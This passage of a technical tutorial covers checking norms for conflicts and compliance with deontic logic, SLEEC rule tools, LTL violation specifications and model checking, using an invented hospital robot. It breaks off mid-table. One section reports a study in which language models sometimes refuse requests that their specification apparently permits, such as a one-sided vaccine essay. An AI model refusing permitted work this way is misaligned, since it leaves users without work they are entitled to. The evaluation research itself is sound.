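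Neither view settles what the robot should do at the door. If there are no dilemmas, either R1 or R5 outweighs the other in this case, but somebody still has to work out which and write it down. If there are dilemmas, the hospital has to decide which rule it would rather the robot break. The choice of view does affect what gets recorded as a violation. If R1 outweighs R5, a robot that stays out has arguably done nothing wrong, whereas in a dilemma it has broken R5, even if staying out was sensible. A hospital that wants to know how often patients in isolation wait for medicine should log the missed delivery in either case.

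Ranking rules by importance can't resolve a conflict between two duties that come from the same rule, though some who deny that dilemmas exist hold that one duty always outranks the other. If rooms 12 and 14, at opposite ends of the building, both request medicine at 10:00, both duties come from R5, so a ranking of rules can't decide between them. The hospital needs a tie-breaker, such as the urgency of the medicine. It could also avoid the conflict by programming the ward terminals to refuse a request while the robot is busy.

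### Searching for conflicts before deployment

A theorem prover can test whether a set of norms is consistent. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, translate standard deontic logic (SDL) into a form that an existing prover, Hyper, can process. To test whether a norm is independent of the others, they replace it with its negation and run the consistency test again. If the result is inconsistent, the original norm already followed from the rest. Hyper finds the contradiction and the redundant rules that logicians had found by hand in a version of Chisholm's paradox about theft and punishment.

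They also test whether a set of norms guarantees a good outcome. In their example, which comes from earlier work on robot ethics, one hospital robot can end a patient's life support and another can delay pain medication. Four ethical codes require different combinations of acts. Hyper shows that only the code forbidding both acts ensures the best outcome, by adding the statement that a worse outcome is permitted and deriving a contradiction. This guarantee applies to ideal worlds, so it holds only if both robots do as they ought.

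The invented rules would pass the consistency test, which requires only one situation where no two rules clash. They don't clash when the robot is outside, no doctor has given an order, and no room has requested anything. The prover would find the conflict between R1 and R5 only if someone entered the isolation room's request as a fact, and anyone who thought to do that probably wouldn't need the prover. A more useful tool would itself search for situations where the rules conflict.

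Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, present such a tool. They call the requirements SLEEC, after the initials in the title, and designed a rule language for them with lawyers, ethicists and psychologists. Rules have the form "when this event happens, then do that". "Within" adds a time limit, "unless" adds an exception, and "otherwise" says what to do if the time limit passes. The relevant parts of R5 and R1 could look like this:

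when RequestFromIsolation then EnterIsolation within 10 minutes

when RequestFromIsolation then not EnterIsolation within 15 minutes unless doctorOrder

R1 changed in translation from a standing ban to a ban of 15 minutes after each request. The language requires a time limit on every prohibition, because an unlimited one would permanently disable a capability. The experts who tried the language named this as the main restriction they ran into. R5 changed too. If its rule mentioned an event called "DeliverPacket", the tool would find no conflict, because the file contains no statement that delivering involves entering.

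The tool translates each rule into a process, which describes every sequence of events the rule allows and uses a special event to mark each passing second. A model checker, a program that systematically explores what a system can do, then runs two of these processes together. It reports a conflict if some sequence leads to a point where nothing more can happen, or where time can pass but no other event is possible. For example, one rule requires a firefighting drone to fly home within a minute when its battery is critical and the air is below 25 °C. Another forbids it to fly home for five minutes after it sounds its alarm. The tool found a sequence in which the battery becomes critical at 20 °C, the alarm sounds 13 seconds later, and after another 47 seconds the drone is both required and forbidden to fly home. The robot's two rules conflict in the same way if the ten minutes run out without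 an order from a doctor.

A rule is redundant relative to another if it allows everything the other allows. For example, "sound the alarm" adds nothing to "sound the alarm within two seconds", so the hospital or drone operator can delete the first rule.

Getir Yaman and colleagues had five experts in fields such as law, ethics and psychology write rules for the drone and for a robot that helps people dress. They added some rules of their own and ran the tool on both sets.

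| | Drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at the start | 17 | 21 |
| Pairs in conflict | 8 | 3 |
| Redundant pairs | 22 | 6 |
| Rules after revision | 9 | 16 |

The experts confirmed that every reported pair was a real problem. The conflicts in the dressing robot's rules arose because different experts had written the same rule with different names for the robot's capabilities. The drone's rules had many redundancies because the drone can do so little that most of the experts wrote similar rules. In both studies the tool mostly caught problems that arise when several people write one file. That is useful, but the figures don't show that experts' values often clash.

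The checks took at most 2,300 seconds for the rules as written. Time limits make the checks slower, because the values the robot measures may change in every second that the model checker has to consider. When the researchers multiplied all the time limits by eight, the redundancy check for the full set of 21 rules didn't finish within six hours.

Checking rules in pairs also misses conflicts among three rules. Suppose the hospital tells the robot to take either the lift or the ramp, not to take the lift during visiting hours, and not to take the ramp when the floor is wet. The robot can satisfy any two of these rules, but it can't satisfy all three when the floor is wet during visiting hours. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) therefore translates all the rules into one logical problem. This method found 62 issues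 in nine case studies with 233 rules.

A conflict is *vacuous* if triggering a rule always leads to a breach, and *situational* if this happens only under particular conditions. Formally, a situational conflict exists when there is some history without a breach, and some course of later measurements, after which nothing the agent does can satisfy all the rules. R1 and R5 conflict situationally, since a doctor's order removes the problem. Without the words "unless doctorOrder", every request from the isolation room would lead to a breach, and the conflict would be vacuous. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends repairing vacuous conflicts first, then situational ones, and leaving redundancies until last because conflicts affect them.

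The same method compares the rules with what people want from the system. In one example, a care robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. The designers also want it to stay with the user for 30 minutes after a fall. The two rules don't conflict, but together they make the 30-minute stay impossible, so the set is too restrictive. A set is insufficient if it allows something people want to prevent. The invented rules would be insufficient for a hospital that objects to music in the corridor at night.

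A simple repair to a conflict between rules can change more than it should. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a home-care robot that must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the user is lying on the floor and refuses help, the robot must not call support for the next few minutes. The rules conflict when the alarm goes off soon after a refusal. The paper suggests shortening the ban to one minute, so that it always ends before the two minutes are up. This removes the conflict, but the robot then respects every refusal for only one minute, even when there is no smoke. An exception for smoke alarms would also remove the conflict, without affecting other refusals. The model checker accepts both repairs, so people who know why the ban exists have to choose between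 them.

### Conflicts in specifications written in prose

Companies that develop language models set out rules for the models' behavior in long prose documents called model specifications or constitutions. A model checker can't process these directly. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for conflicts by experiment instead.

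The researchers started from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models express in ordinary use. They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had language models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. One request, for example, asks for a paragraph assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. With variants that favored one value or the other, this produced more than 410,000 scenarios. The researchers removed near-duplicates and analyzed the remaining 300,000 or so. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the requests. A Claude model scored each response from 0 to 6 by how strongly it favored each value, and the researchers measured disagreement by the spread of the scores.

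At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000. These disagreements alone are weak evidence about any specification, because models from different companies learn from different documents. Zhang and colleagues also checked responses from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, then the only detailed one available to the public. Three models from different companies judged by majority vote whether each response complied. A verdict of "ambiguous" counted as a failure.

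All five models failed together in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models strongly disagreed. The rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest. In some of these scenarios, the rules really do conflict. When a user asks for information that could be used for research or for harm, answering may break the safety rules, and refusing may break the instruction to assume best intentions.

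Five failures don't prove a conflict, however, because a sixth response might have complied. The SLEEC tools check every sequence of events that the rules allow, whereas this experiment covers only the responses that five models wrote. Disagreement can also result from a gap in the specification. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defense, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer alternatives. The judges accepted all the responses, so the specification apparently leaves open how helpful a refusal should be.

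Agreement between models does not show that a specification is free of conflict either. The OpenAI models all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. According to Zhang and colleagues, the refusals break the specification's rule about presenting views from any point on a spectrum of opinion, while the models were apparently following its rules on factual accuracy.

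The judges often disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged problems in 48% of the responses, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged them in about 36%. Any two of the judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. Claude flagged a response that left them out for breaking the rule on factual accuracy, but o3 found nothing false in it. The failure rates are therefore rough, and they describe models from 2025 or earlier. The method is more convincing as a way to find passages that a specification's writers should reread.

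### Rules that inaction always satisfies

A specifier can also avoid searching for conflicts by choosing rules that can't conflict. If every rule forbids an action and the agent can always do nothing, then doing nothing satisfies all the rules in every situation. This is true however many prohibitions are added, and showing it doesn't require a list of situations. This approach seems well suited to absolute limits on a language model, which can always decline a request.

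The rules have to forbid acts by the agent, though. An idle robot breaks "Do not leave a request unanswered for more than ten minutes", even though the rule is worded as a prohibition. R1 qualifies only if it forbids entering the isolation room rather than being in it, since a porter could move an idle robot into the room. R3 doesn't qualify, because it requires a robot in the room to run the disinfection cycle. Doing nothing must also be possible, which it isn't for a drone in the air with a failing battery.

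Of the invented rules that a robot can break, only R1 and R2 pass this test. A robot that never leaves its charger obeys both but delivers no medicine. The hospital bought the robot to do what R5 requires, and the argument excludes rules of that kind. OpenAI's specification as a whole has a similar difficulty because its rules include duties to help, which a model can break by refusing.

The hospital could keep R5 but place it on a lower level than the prohibitions. The prohibitions then can't conflict with each other, and when one of them conflicts with R5, the robot stays out. The hospital would still need a tie-breaker for simultaneous requests from rooms 12 and 14, and a rule for the patient in the isolation room, who would still be waiting at 10:10. It could add "otherwise CallNurse" to R5, but that clause would take effect only after the time limit has passed. A separate rule could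 have the robot call a nurse at 10:00, as soon as it receives a request it isn't allowed to fulfill.

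## Stating norms in temporal logic so that runs can be checked

Whether the robot has followed R5 depends on a request at one moment and a delivery at another, so a single snapshot of the ward isn't enough to check it. A checker needs the run, which is the sequence of states the system passes through, and a language for describing runs. Engineers often use linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli applied to programs in 1977.

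Encoders choose linear temporal logic (LTL) largely because norms written in it can be checked with existing tools. A model checker can search a design for a run that breaks an LTL formula, and industry has used the method on large systems. Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis received the 2007 Turing Award for developing model checking. Other programs check logs against formulas. In *Checking Traces for Regulatory Conformance*, Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues (2008) treat a blood bank's database as a run, in which each new donation or test produces a new state, and check it against the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration.

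### Always, eventually and until

An LTL formula is true or false at a given moment in a run. The truth of a plain proposition, such as *e*, "the robot is in the isolation room", depends only on the state at that moment. The labelling function determines which propositions are true in a state. Three operators make a formula's truth depend on later moments as well.

"Always A" means that A holds now and at every later moment, so "always ¬e" is true if the robot stays out of the isolation room for the rest of the run. "Eventually A" means that A holds now or at some later moment, so "eventually *delivered*" is true if the packet arrives at some point. "A until B" means that B holds now or later, and that A holds at every moment before then. "*locked* until *delivered*" is true if the medicine tray stays locked until the packet arrives. If the packet never arrives, the formula is false even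 if the tray stays locked, because "A until B" requires B to hold at some point.

Logicians abbreviate "always", "eventually" and "until" as G, F and U, but F also stands for "forbidden", so spelling the operators out is safer. "Always A" is equivalent to "not eventually ¬A". Obligation and permission are related in the same way, since P A means ¬O¬A. Someone encoding norms could easily conclude from this parallel that "always" can stand for obligation and "eventually" for permission.

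### An invented Privacy Act

In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori (2014) tested this idea on an invented Privacy Act with a structure based on Australian law. Section 1 forbids collecting personal information without a court order. Section 2 provides a defense for anyone who collects personal information illegally but destroys it before accessing it. Section 3 forbids organizations from collecting medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information. The Act defines personal and medical information so that they don't overlap.

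On Governatori's reading, a checker should return the following verdicts.

| Court order | Personal information | Medical information | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | collected or not | collected or not | compliant |
| no | not collected | not collected | compliant |
| no | collected, then destroyed | not collected | weakly compliant |
| no | collected and kept | collected or not | violation |
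| no | collected or not | collected | violation |

A prohibition must hold throughout a period, so he writes it as "always not". Permission is usually defined as the absence of a contrary obligation, so it has to be "eventually". With a court order, "always not collected" and "eventually collected" would contradict each other, so he also limits the first prohibition to cases without an order. The result is four formulas, written with words in place of his letters.

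1. If there is no order, then either *personal* is never true, or it is true at some moment and *destroyed* is true then or later.
2. *order* → eventually *personal*
3. always ¬*personal* → always ¬*medical*
4. eventually *personal* → eventually *medical*

Suppose a company without a court order collects personal and medical information on Monday, then destroys the personal information unread on Tuesday. Formula 1 is true because the destruction follows the collection. Formula 2 is true because there is no order. Formula 3 is true because its condition, that the company never collects personal information, is false. Formula 4 is true because the company collects both kinds. The formulas stay true at every later moment, so a checker reports that the company complied. But the company never had permission to collect personal information, so under Section 3 it had no right to collect medical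 information either.

Governatori described the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including corporate counsel, high court judges and law professors. All agreed without hesitation that collecting the medical information was illegal. He calls this a "pseudo empirical validation" because only a court, or another body with the power to interpret such an Act, could settle the matter. The group was also small, and its answers concern the meaning of the Act, not the limits of LTL.

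The encoding has other faults. The company passes the check only because it committed the second offense. If it had collected no medical information, formula 4 would be false, and the checker would reject a run that is weakly compliant under the Act. Formula 2 turns a permission into an obligation, much as the encoding of the U-turn rule required every driver to make a U-turn. A police force that obtains a court order and then decides not to use it therefore breaks the specification.

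### The reply with three formulas

In *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) attribute these results to the translation, which wrongly treats "permitted" as "will happen" and "forbidden" as "won't happen". Formula 3 was meant to forbid collecting medical information whenever collecting personal information is forbidden, but its restriction on medical information lapses as soon as somebody collects personal information, legally or not. Mally's system had a similar flaw, since it failed to distinguish what ought to be from what is.

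They write no formula for "forbidden" or "permitted". They describe the runs that deserve each verdict, as follows (with one redundant condition removed).

- *Compliant:* always (*order* or (¬*personal* and ¬*medical*))
- *Weakly compliant:* eventually (¬*order* and *personal*), and always ((¬*order* and *personal*) → eventually *destroyed*), and always (¬*order* → ¬*medical*)
- *Violating:* eventually (¬*order* and (*medical* or (*personal* and not eventually *destroyed*)))

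Alechina and colleagues correctly claim that each possible run satisfies exactly one of these formulas. A run in which somebody collects medical information without an order satisfies only the third. Among the remaining runs, those without any unauthorized collection of personal information satisfy only the first. The others satisfy only the second if destruction follows every such collection, and only the third if even one is not followed by destruction. The disputed run includes an unauthorized collection of medical information, so it is classified as violating. Without that collection, it would be weakly compliant, as the Act requires.

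The formulas still simplify Section 2. The defense requires the company to destroy the information before accessing it, but "eventually *destroyed*" would also excuse a company that reads everything first. In a footnote, Alechina and colleagues suggest "¬*read* until *destroyed*" as a better condition. They also note that a real law would set a time limit. Without one, a program monitoring the company could never report a failure to destroy the information, because the company could still destroy it later.

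### The cost of a new exception

Governatori had partly anticipated this reply. He concedes that his example defeats one encoding and doesn't show that LTL can't represent the Act. He also expects the same paradox in any logic that counts something as permitted if it happens in at least one legal state. After a violation has been compensated, the resulting state is still legal in a way, so such a logic counts the violation itself as permitted. He says the paradox is easy to reproduce in SDL but doesn't show a derivation.

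He objects that a solution like the three formulas requires people to work out which norms apply and which runs violate them before they can write the specification. He adds that if they derive the specification from a system's own runs, that system will always pass the check and they will learn nothing from it. The second objection doesn't apply to Alechina and colleagues, who started from the Act and whose formulas can detect a violation by any company, but the first does, and a small change to the Act shows how much it matters.

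Suppose that a new Section 4 permits hospitals to collect personal information in an emergency. The term *order* appears five times in the three formulas, and the encoder has to replace each occurrence with "*order* or *emergency*". One occurrence concerns only medical information, which Section 4 doesn't mention. The encoder has to notice that it changes too, because Section 3 permits anyone who may collect personal information to collect medical information. If she updates only the formula for violations, a hospital that collects and keeps a patient's address in an emergency satisfies none of the three formulas and gets no verdict. In defeasible deontic logic, she would add one permissive rule and give it priority over the ban, and the existing rule for Section 3 would extend the permission to medical information.

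She could reduce the work by defining a proposition *authorized* and using it everywhere in place of *order*, so that the next exception changes only one definition. This works well for the Privacy Act because both prohibitions have the same exception. Exceptions in real regulations are more complicated. Dinesh and colleagues cite a rule that blood banks must test every donation for hepatitis B, except donations of source plasma. The full rule has six exceptions, which other statements qualify further, and one statement can be an exception to several others. Merging all these statements into a single formula per obligation can make the result exponentially larger than the original text.

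They extend LTL so that each statement carries a label, "obligation" or "permission", and an obligation can refer to other statements by number. When the checker finds a donation of source plasma in the log, it uses statement 2, which permits the blood bank not to test the donation, so the obligation in statement 1 doesn't apply. No run can violate a permission, so permissions affect the result only through the obligations that refer to them. The specification stays close to the text of the regulation, but resolving the references can take a lot of computing time, and the checker is efficient only for rule books that meet an additional condition.

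So the dispute was more about who does the normative reasoning than about what LTL can express. With plain LTL, the person encoding the norms does this reasoning before the checker starts, and has to redo at least some of it when the rules change.

### Duties triggered by facts and by violations

Under Section 2 of the Act, the duty to destroy what has been collected must arise only if the collection was a violation. Governatori points out that if the section were formalized as the ordinary contrary-to-duty obligation it resembles (do not collect, and if you have collected, destroy), even a police force with a court order would have to destroy what it had lawfully collected. He calls a duty that arises from the violation of another obligation a compensatory obligation. Fulfilling it makes the situation legal again, though less than ideal.

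R3 is different, because its trigger is the fact that the robot is in the isolation room. With *c* for "the disinfection cycle is running" and *d* for "a doctor's order to enter is in force", the two kinds of duty look like this:

triggered by the fact: always (e → c)

triggered by the violation: always ((e and ¬d) → c).

Under the second formula, a robot that enters on a doctor's order would have no duty to disinfect itself. Chaining R1 and R3 in defeasible deontic logic has the same fault.

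The encoder has to spell out the violation as "in the room without an order" because LTL has no proposition for "R1 is in force". Governatori first tried to express "forbidden and done" as "always ¬*personal* and *personal*". That formula can never be true because "always" includes the present moment, so a duty that depends on it would never arise.

A duty triggered by a violation doesn't always compensate for it. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) gives the example of a person who drops litter in a plaza. Picking up the litter repairs the violation, whereas a fine punishes it, and the city may want to impose the fine only if the person hasn't picked up the litter within a certain time. The paper expresses this with a second norm, which has its own deadline and comes into force when somebody violates the first. The city decides whether a repair also clears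 the person's record, so the encoder shouldn't assume that it does.

Compensation also requires a definite moment of violation. "Deliver the packet or call a nurse" gives the robot a choice, while "deliver the packet, and if you fail, call a nurse" creates the second duty only after the robot fails the first. Pace and Schneider show in *Challenges in the Specification of Full Contracts* how people can disagree about that moment. In their example, a law requires John to hand in form A on Monday and form B on Tuesday, unless officials stop him. He spends Monday on the beach, and the police arrest him as Tuesday begins. The police argue that he broke the law on Monday. His lawyer replies that the duty covered both forms, and that officials stopped him from completing it.

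Pace and Schneider propose that an obligation fails as soon as nobody can fulfill it, which favors the police. For R5, a checker with only the formula and the log still has to wait until the ten minutes are over. A checker that also has the robot's top speed could report at 10:06 that a robot eight minutes away has already failed, and a nurse might then fetch the medicine herself.

### Writing down the violation instead of the duty

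Recent work accepts a point from each side of the Privacy Act dispute. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan write in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* that no LTL formula "faithfully models an obligation", but that a formula can describe the conditions under which an agent violates one. Such a formula is a violation specification if it is true of exactly the runs in which the agent violates the norm.

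The idea comes from Anderson's reduction, which defines an obligation by the violation that follows if it isn't met. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reduction is formally useful whether or not it explains what an obligation is. A hospital's checker needs only a list of what counts as a violation, which the hospital's rules supply. The encyclopedia notes that the definition seems circular as an explanation if "violation" means a failure to meet an obligation. If it means liability to punishment, the definition may still be circular, because liability may just mean that others are permitted to punish.

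Anderson's single violation mark was too coarse. Mellema and Dignum describe how researchers extended his idea to logics of action and time. One later system gave each norm its own numbered mark, which was enough to handle some contrary-to-duty obligations. If the robot is in the isolation room without an order, R1's mark is true whether the cycle is on or off, but R3's is true only if the cycle is off. The checker can therefore report both the breach of R1 and the duty to run the cycle, without the contradiction in Chisholm's paradox.

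An encoder could also write a formula for compliance, as Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan do before they turn to violations in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024). For a conditional duty, it has the form "always (trigger → content)". Its negation, "eventually (trigger and not content)", is the violation specification, so a checker that only passes or fails whole runs can use either formula. The choice matters for scoring because the compliance formula is also true when the trigger never occurs. A robot that spends a quiet night on its charger complies with R5 every second. For this reason, training methods penalize violations instead of rewarding compliance.

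Each of the three kinds of duty has its own violation specification. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, by Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, also uses these specifications.

| Kind of obligation | What it requires | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | the content, whenever the trigger is true | eventually (trigger and ¬content) |
| Maintenance | the content at every moment from the trigger to the deadline | eventually (trigger and (¬deadline until ¬content)) |
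| Achievement | the content at least once between the trigger and the deadline | eventually (trigger and (¬content until deadline)) |

The second formula is true if the content fails at some moment and no deadline has come before that moment. The third is true if the deadline arrives and the content hasn't been true at any moment since the trigger. A deadline can be an event instead of a clock time. In one of their experiments, an agent playing Pac-Man must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.

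### The violation specifications for R1, R3 and R5

R1 is a maintenance obligation that is always in force and has no deadline. With a trigger that is always true and a deadline that never comes, the maintenance formula reduces to "eventually *e*". R4 makes an exception, so the formula needs a second condition:

R1, with R4: eventually (e and ¬d).

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler keep the permission in a separate exception specification, which for R4 would be "eventually (*e* and *d*)". This makes the permission easier to find in the file, but the checker then has to match exceptions to violations moment by moment. If the robot enters on a doctor's order in the morning and without one in the afternoon, both "eventually *e*" and the exception specification are true of the day as a whole, so a checker that cancels one against the other would excuse the afternoon entry. The definition of *d* matters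 too, because if *d* stays true once a doctor has given an order, a single order in January permits the robot to enter for the rest of the year.

R3 is an immediate obligation:

R3: eventually (e and ¬c).

This leaves the cycle no time to start. If starting takes five seconds, a robot that switches the cycle on at the door violates R3 on every visit. Starting it in the corridor would violate R2, whose violation specification is "eventually (¬e and c)". A better solution is to rewrite R3 as an achievement obligation to have the cycle running within, say, ten seconds of entry, and a maintenance obligation to keep it running from then on.

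R5 is an achievement obligation. For room 12 it becomes

R5: eventually (*request* and (¬*delivered* until *timeup*)).

Under this formula, a packet that arrives at the moment *timeup* becomes true is late. Since R5 allows delivery "within 10 minutes", *timeup* should become true at the first recorded moment after the ten minutes. If room 14 also requests medicine, the encoder needs a second copy of the formula with its own three propositions, because otherwise a delivery to room 12 would count for both rooms. Dinesh and colleagues avoid such copies by using variables that stand for individual donations.

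The labelling function also determines what "deliver" means, which the formula does not specify: it makes *delivered* true either when the packet reaches the tray or when the nurse takes it.

Violation specifications can describe a conflict between rules without contradicting each other. When the isolation room requests medicine and no doctor has given an order, no run satisfies the compliance formulas for both R1 and R5, so a checker that required both would reject everything the robot could do. A checker that uses violation specifications instead reports which of the two rules the robot broke.

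A formula stating that a violation "eventually" occurs is true after one violation and stays true, so by itself it can't distinguish one unauthorized entry from twelve. Mellema and Dignum solve this by labelling each violation with the norm, the agent and the time. Neufeld and colleagues translate each formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the run state by state and signals a violation when it reaches a final state, and then reset it to detect the next one. After a missed deadline, the automaton returns to its starting point and waits for a new trigger. After a breach of a maintenance obligation, it goes back only one step, because the obligation is still in force.

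If the log records one state per second, a robot that spends a minute in the isolation room without an order violates R1 about sixty times. Counting this way is reasonable if the risk of infection grows with the time spent there. A hospital that wants to count entries into the room instead should define *e* as "the robot crosses the threshold" before comparing this robot with one whose log records a state every ten seconds.

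## Checking a system's design or policy against its obligations

Checking the robot's log reveals an unauthorized entry only after it has happened, but the hospital can check the robot's design or policy before its first round. The policy determines which action the robot takes in each state. The usual method is model checking, which the SLEEC tools use to compare rules with one another. It can also check a model of the robot against a rule.

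### Model checking step by step

1. *Build a model.* Engineers list the states that the robot and its surroundings can be in, and the steps that lead from one state to another. Suppose the robot can be in the corridor, room 12 or the isolation room. The disinfection cycle is on or off, a doctor's order is in force or not, and the latest request came from room 12, the isolation room or nobody. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 states.
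2. *Write a formula.* For R1 with the exception in R4, it is "always ¬(e and ¬d)", meaning that the robot is never in the isolation room without an order.
3. *Search exhaustively.* The model checker starts from the initial state, follows every possible step and continues until it finds no new states.
4. *Read the result.* If no reachable state breaks the formula, every run of the model satisfies R1. Otherwise the checker returns a counterexample, a path to the violation. Here the isolation room requests medicine, no doctor gives an order, and the robot drives in.

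A counterexample to "the robot eventually delivers the packet" has to be a run in which the robot never delivers it, so the run ends in a loop, such as the robot driving between the corridor and room 12 forever.

The search covers every run of the model, including ones that a tester wouldn't think of. But each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so twenty more would turn 36 states into almost 38 million. The result also holds only for the model. If the engineers left out the porter who sometimes carries the robot, the checker can't find a run in which he carries it into the isolation room.

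The formula in step 2 describes a violation and contains no "ought". One way to add norms is to label the model's actions. *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (Ghosh and Smith, 2025) presents a prototype that labels actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, then queries the model in temporal logic. Another way is to use a logic of agency, which puts the "ought" in the formula itself.

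### What an agent sees to

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, distinguish four claims about a self-driving car: it *will* change lanes, perhaps because it hits a slippery patch; it *can* change lanes; it *sees to it that* it changes lanes; and it *ought* to change lanes. None of these claims implies all the others. To express all four, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use Dominance Act Utilitarianism, a logic from John Horty's 2001 book on agency.

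The logic represents time as a tree that branches into possible futures. An action is the set of futures that remain possible once the agent has taken it. An agent sees to it that A if A is true in every one of those futures. *Deliberately* seeing to it also requires that A could have been false. A robot locked in a cupboard sees to it that it is outside the isolation room, but not deliberately, because it could not have been inside.

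To define "ought", the designer gives each possible future a numerical value. One action dominates another if it is better whatever the other agents do and whatever happens by chance. The best actions are those that no other action dominates. The agent ought to see to it that A if every best available action guarantees A.

### Three actions at the door

Suppose the robot is outside the isolation room without a doctor's order and can take one of three actions. How well each action turns out depends partly on chance, and the designers have assigned these values to the possible outcomes.

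| Action | Worst outcome | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| stay out, cycle off | 8 | 9 |
| enter, cycle on | 5 | 7 |
| enter, cycle off | 1 | 4 |

The worst outcome of staying out is better than the best outcome of entering, so staying out is the single best action. Staying out guarantees both "the robot is out" and "the cycle is off", and the robot therefore ought to see to both.

For R3, the checker evaluates only futures in which the robot enters. Of the two remaining actions, entering with the cycle on has the higher value (5 rather than 4), so given that the robot enters, it ought to run the cycle. *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) handles Prakken and Sergot's cottage example in the same way, with a value of 9 for no fence, 8 for a white fence and 7 for a fence of another color.

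The hospital can also test R3 by forcing the violation. It deletes every action at the door except entering with the cycle off, advances the model by that step, and runs the check from the resulting state. Suppose starting the cycle there is worth 4 to 6, waiting 1 to 3, and driving out contaminated 0 to 2. Starting the cycle is the single best action, so the robot ought to do it. Unlike the conditional check, this one includes options that exist only after the robot enters, such as driving out.

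But the forced check can't be used for R1. The robot's present position is the same whatever it does next, so every best action guarantees "the robot is in the isolation room", and the logic treats this as a duty. Shea-Blymyer describes the same flaw using the example of a cottage whose fence is unavoidable. The hospital should record the breach of R1 before moving on to the second state.

### Checking a highway controller

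The algorithm that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give for an unconditional duty follows the definition closely.

1. List the actions available in the current state.
2. For each action, build a copy of the model in which the agent has to take that action first.
3. Compute the highest and lowest value of any run of that copy. The value of a run can be, for example, its lowest single value or a sum that gives later steps less weight.
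4. Discard every action whose highest value is below the lowest value of some other action.
5. For each remaining action, have an ordinary model checker test whether all runs satisfy A. If they do for every remaining action, the agent has the duty. One failure is enough to show that it doesn't.

In the worst case, the computation grows linearly with the size of the model but exponentially with the length of the formula. Conditional duties need more computation because the program has to unroll the model as far ahead as the condition reaches. If each state has up to three successors, a condition about the next ten steps can produce 59,049 paths, and one about the next twenty can produce about 3.5 billion.

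Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried their program on a published controller that lets a car join a highway, cruise and leave. They give no run times, and the model is small enough to draw in one figure, so the case study shows that the method works but not how far it scales.

The most instructive result is that the program found no duty for the car to avoid collisions, except in the state where it had already given up entering the highway. In this logic, an agent has a duty to secure only what it can guarantee, and in every other state a reckless driver could hit the car whatever it did. Even the conditional duty "given that there is never a collision, see to it that there is never a collision" did not hold. The condition limits which futures the program compares, but the car's actions still leave collisions possible.

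R1 would fail in the same way in a hospital where a porter can pick the robot up at any time. The robot couldn't guarantee that it stays out of the isolation room, so the check would find no duty to stay out. For the car, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest instead that it ought not to deliberately see to a collision. The robot would then have a duty not to see to its own entry, and the porter would no longer matter. This version is rather weak, though. The robot could take an action that leads into the isolation room 99 times out of 100 and still comply, because the action doesn't guarantee entry.

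### Testing a rule book for unwanted consequences

The same logic can show what a set of rules implies before anyone builds a controller. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalized part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from Intel's Mobileye division. Under one rule, drivers must wait to be given the right of way instead of taking it. Their first formula required each car to see to it that it either doesn't proceed or has been given the right of way by everyone else. A car that slides forward on a wet road can no longer satisfy the first condition, so the formula obliges it to make everyone else give way, which is absurd. The same problem arose with the robot that ought to be "out or playing music."

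They replaced the formula with "if the car has not been given the right of way, it does not proceed". But in this logic "if A, then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B", so the derivation seems to apply to the replacement too, and a sliding car would still have a duty to see to it that it has the right of way.

Under Mobileye's rules, a car isn't responsible for accidents between other cars. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret this as permission not to refrain from causing such an accident, for example by braking repeatedly. In Horty's logic, deliberately not refraining from something is the same as doing it, so on this reading the rules permit a car to facilitate accidents. Mobileye could reply that its rules just don't address the matter, but that doesn't help much if a program treats whatever no rule forbids as permitted.

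In this logic, a robot can also lose a duty that it hasn't fulfilled but still could. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas construct a case in which a robot ought to see to it that it eventually delivers a packet, but does something else first. It can still deliver, but the duty disappears because its poor choice has led to a state where the best action no longer includes the delivery. They prove that the duty carries over if the robot chooses a best action and delivery isn't possible yet. A hospital that wants R5 to bind a robot that dawdles has to make sure that the values keep delivery worthwhile in the states that dawdling leads to.

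### Wrong values

The logic derives duties from values, so if the values are wrong, the duties will be wrong too, and the check will test the system against those wrong duties. Suppose the designers want faster deliveries, so they add a bonus each time the robot enters the isolation room, where it can hand over the packet.

| Bonus | Stay out, cycle off | Enter, cycle on | Enter, cycle off | What the robot ought to see to |
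|---|---|---|---|---|
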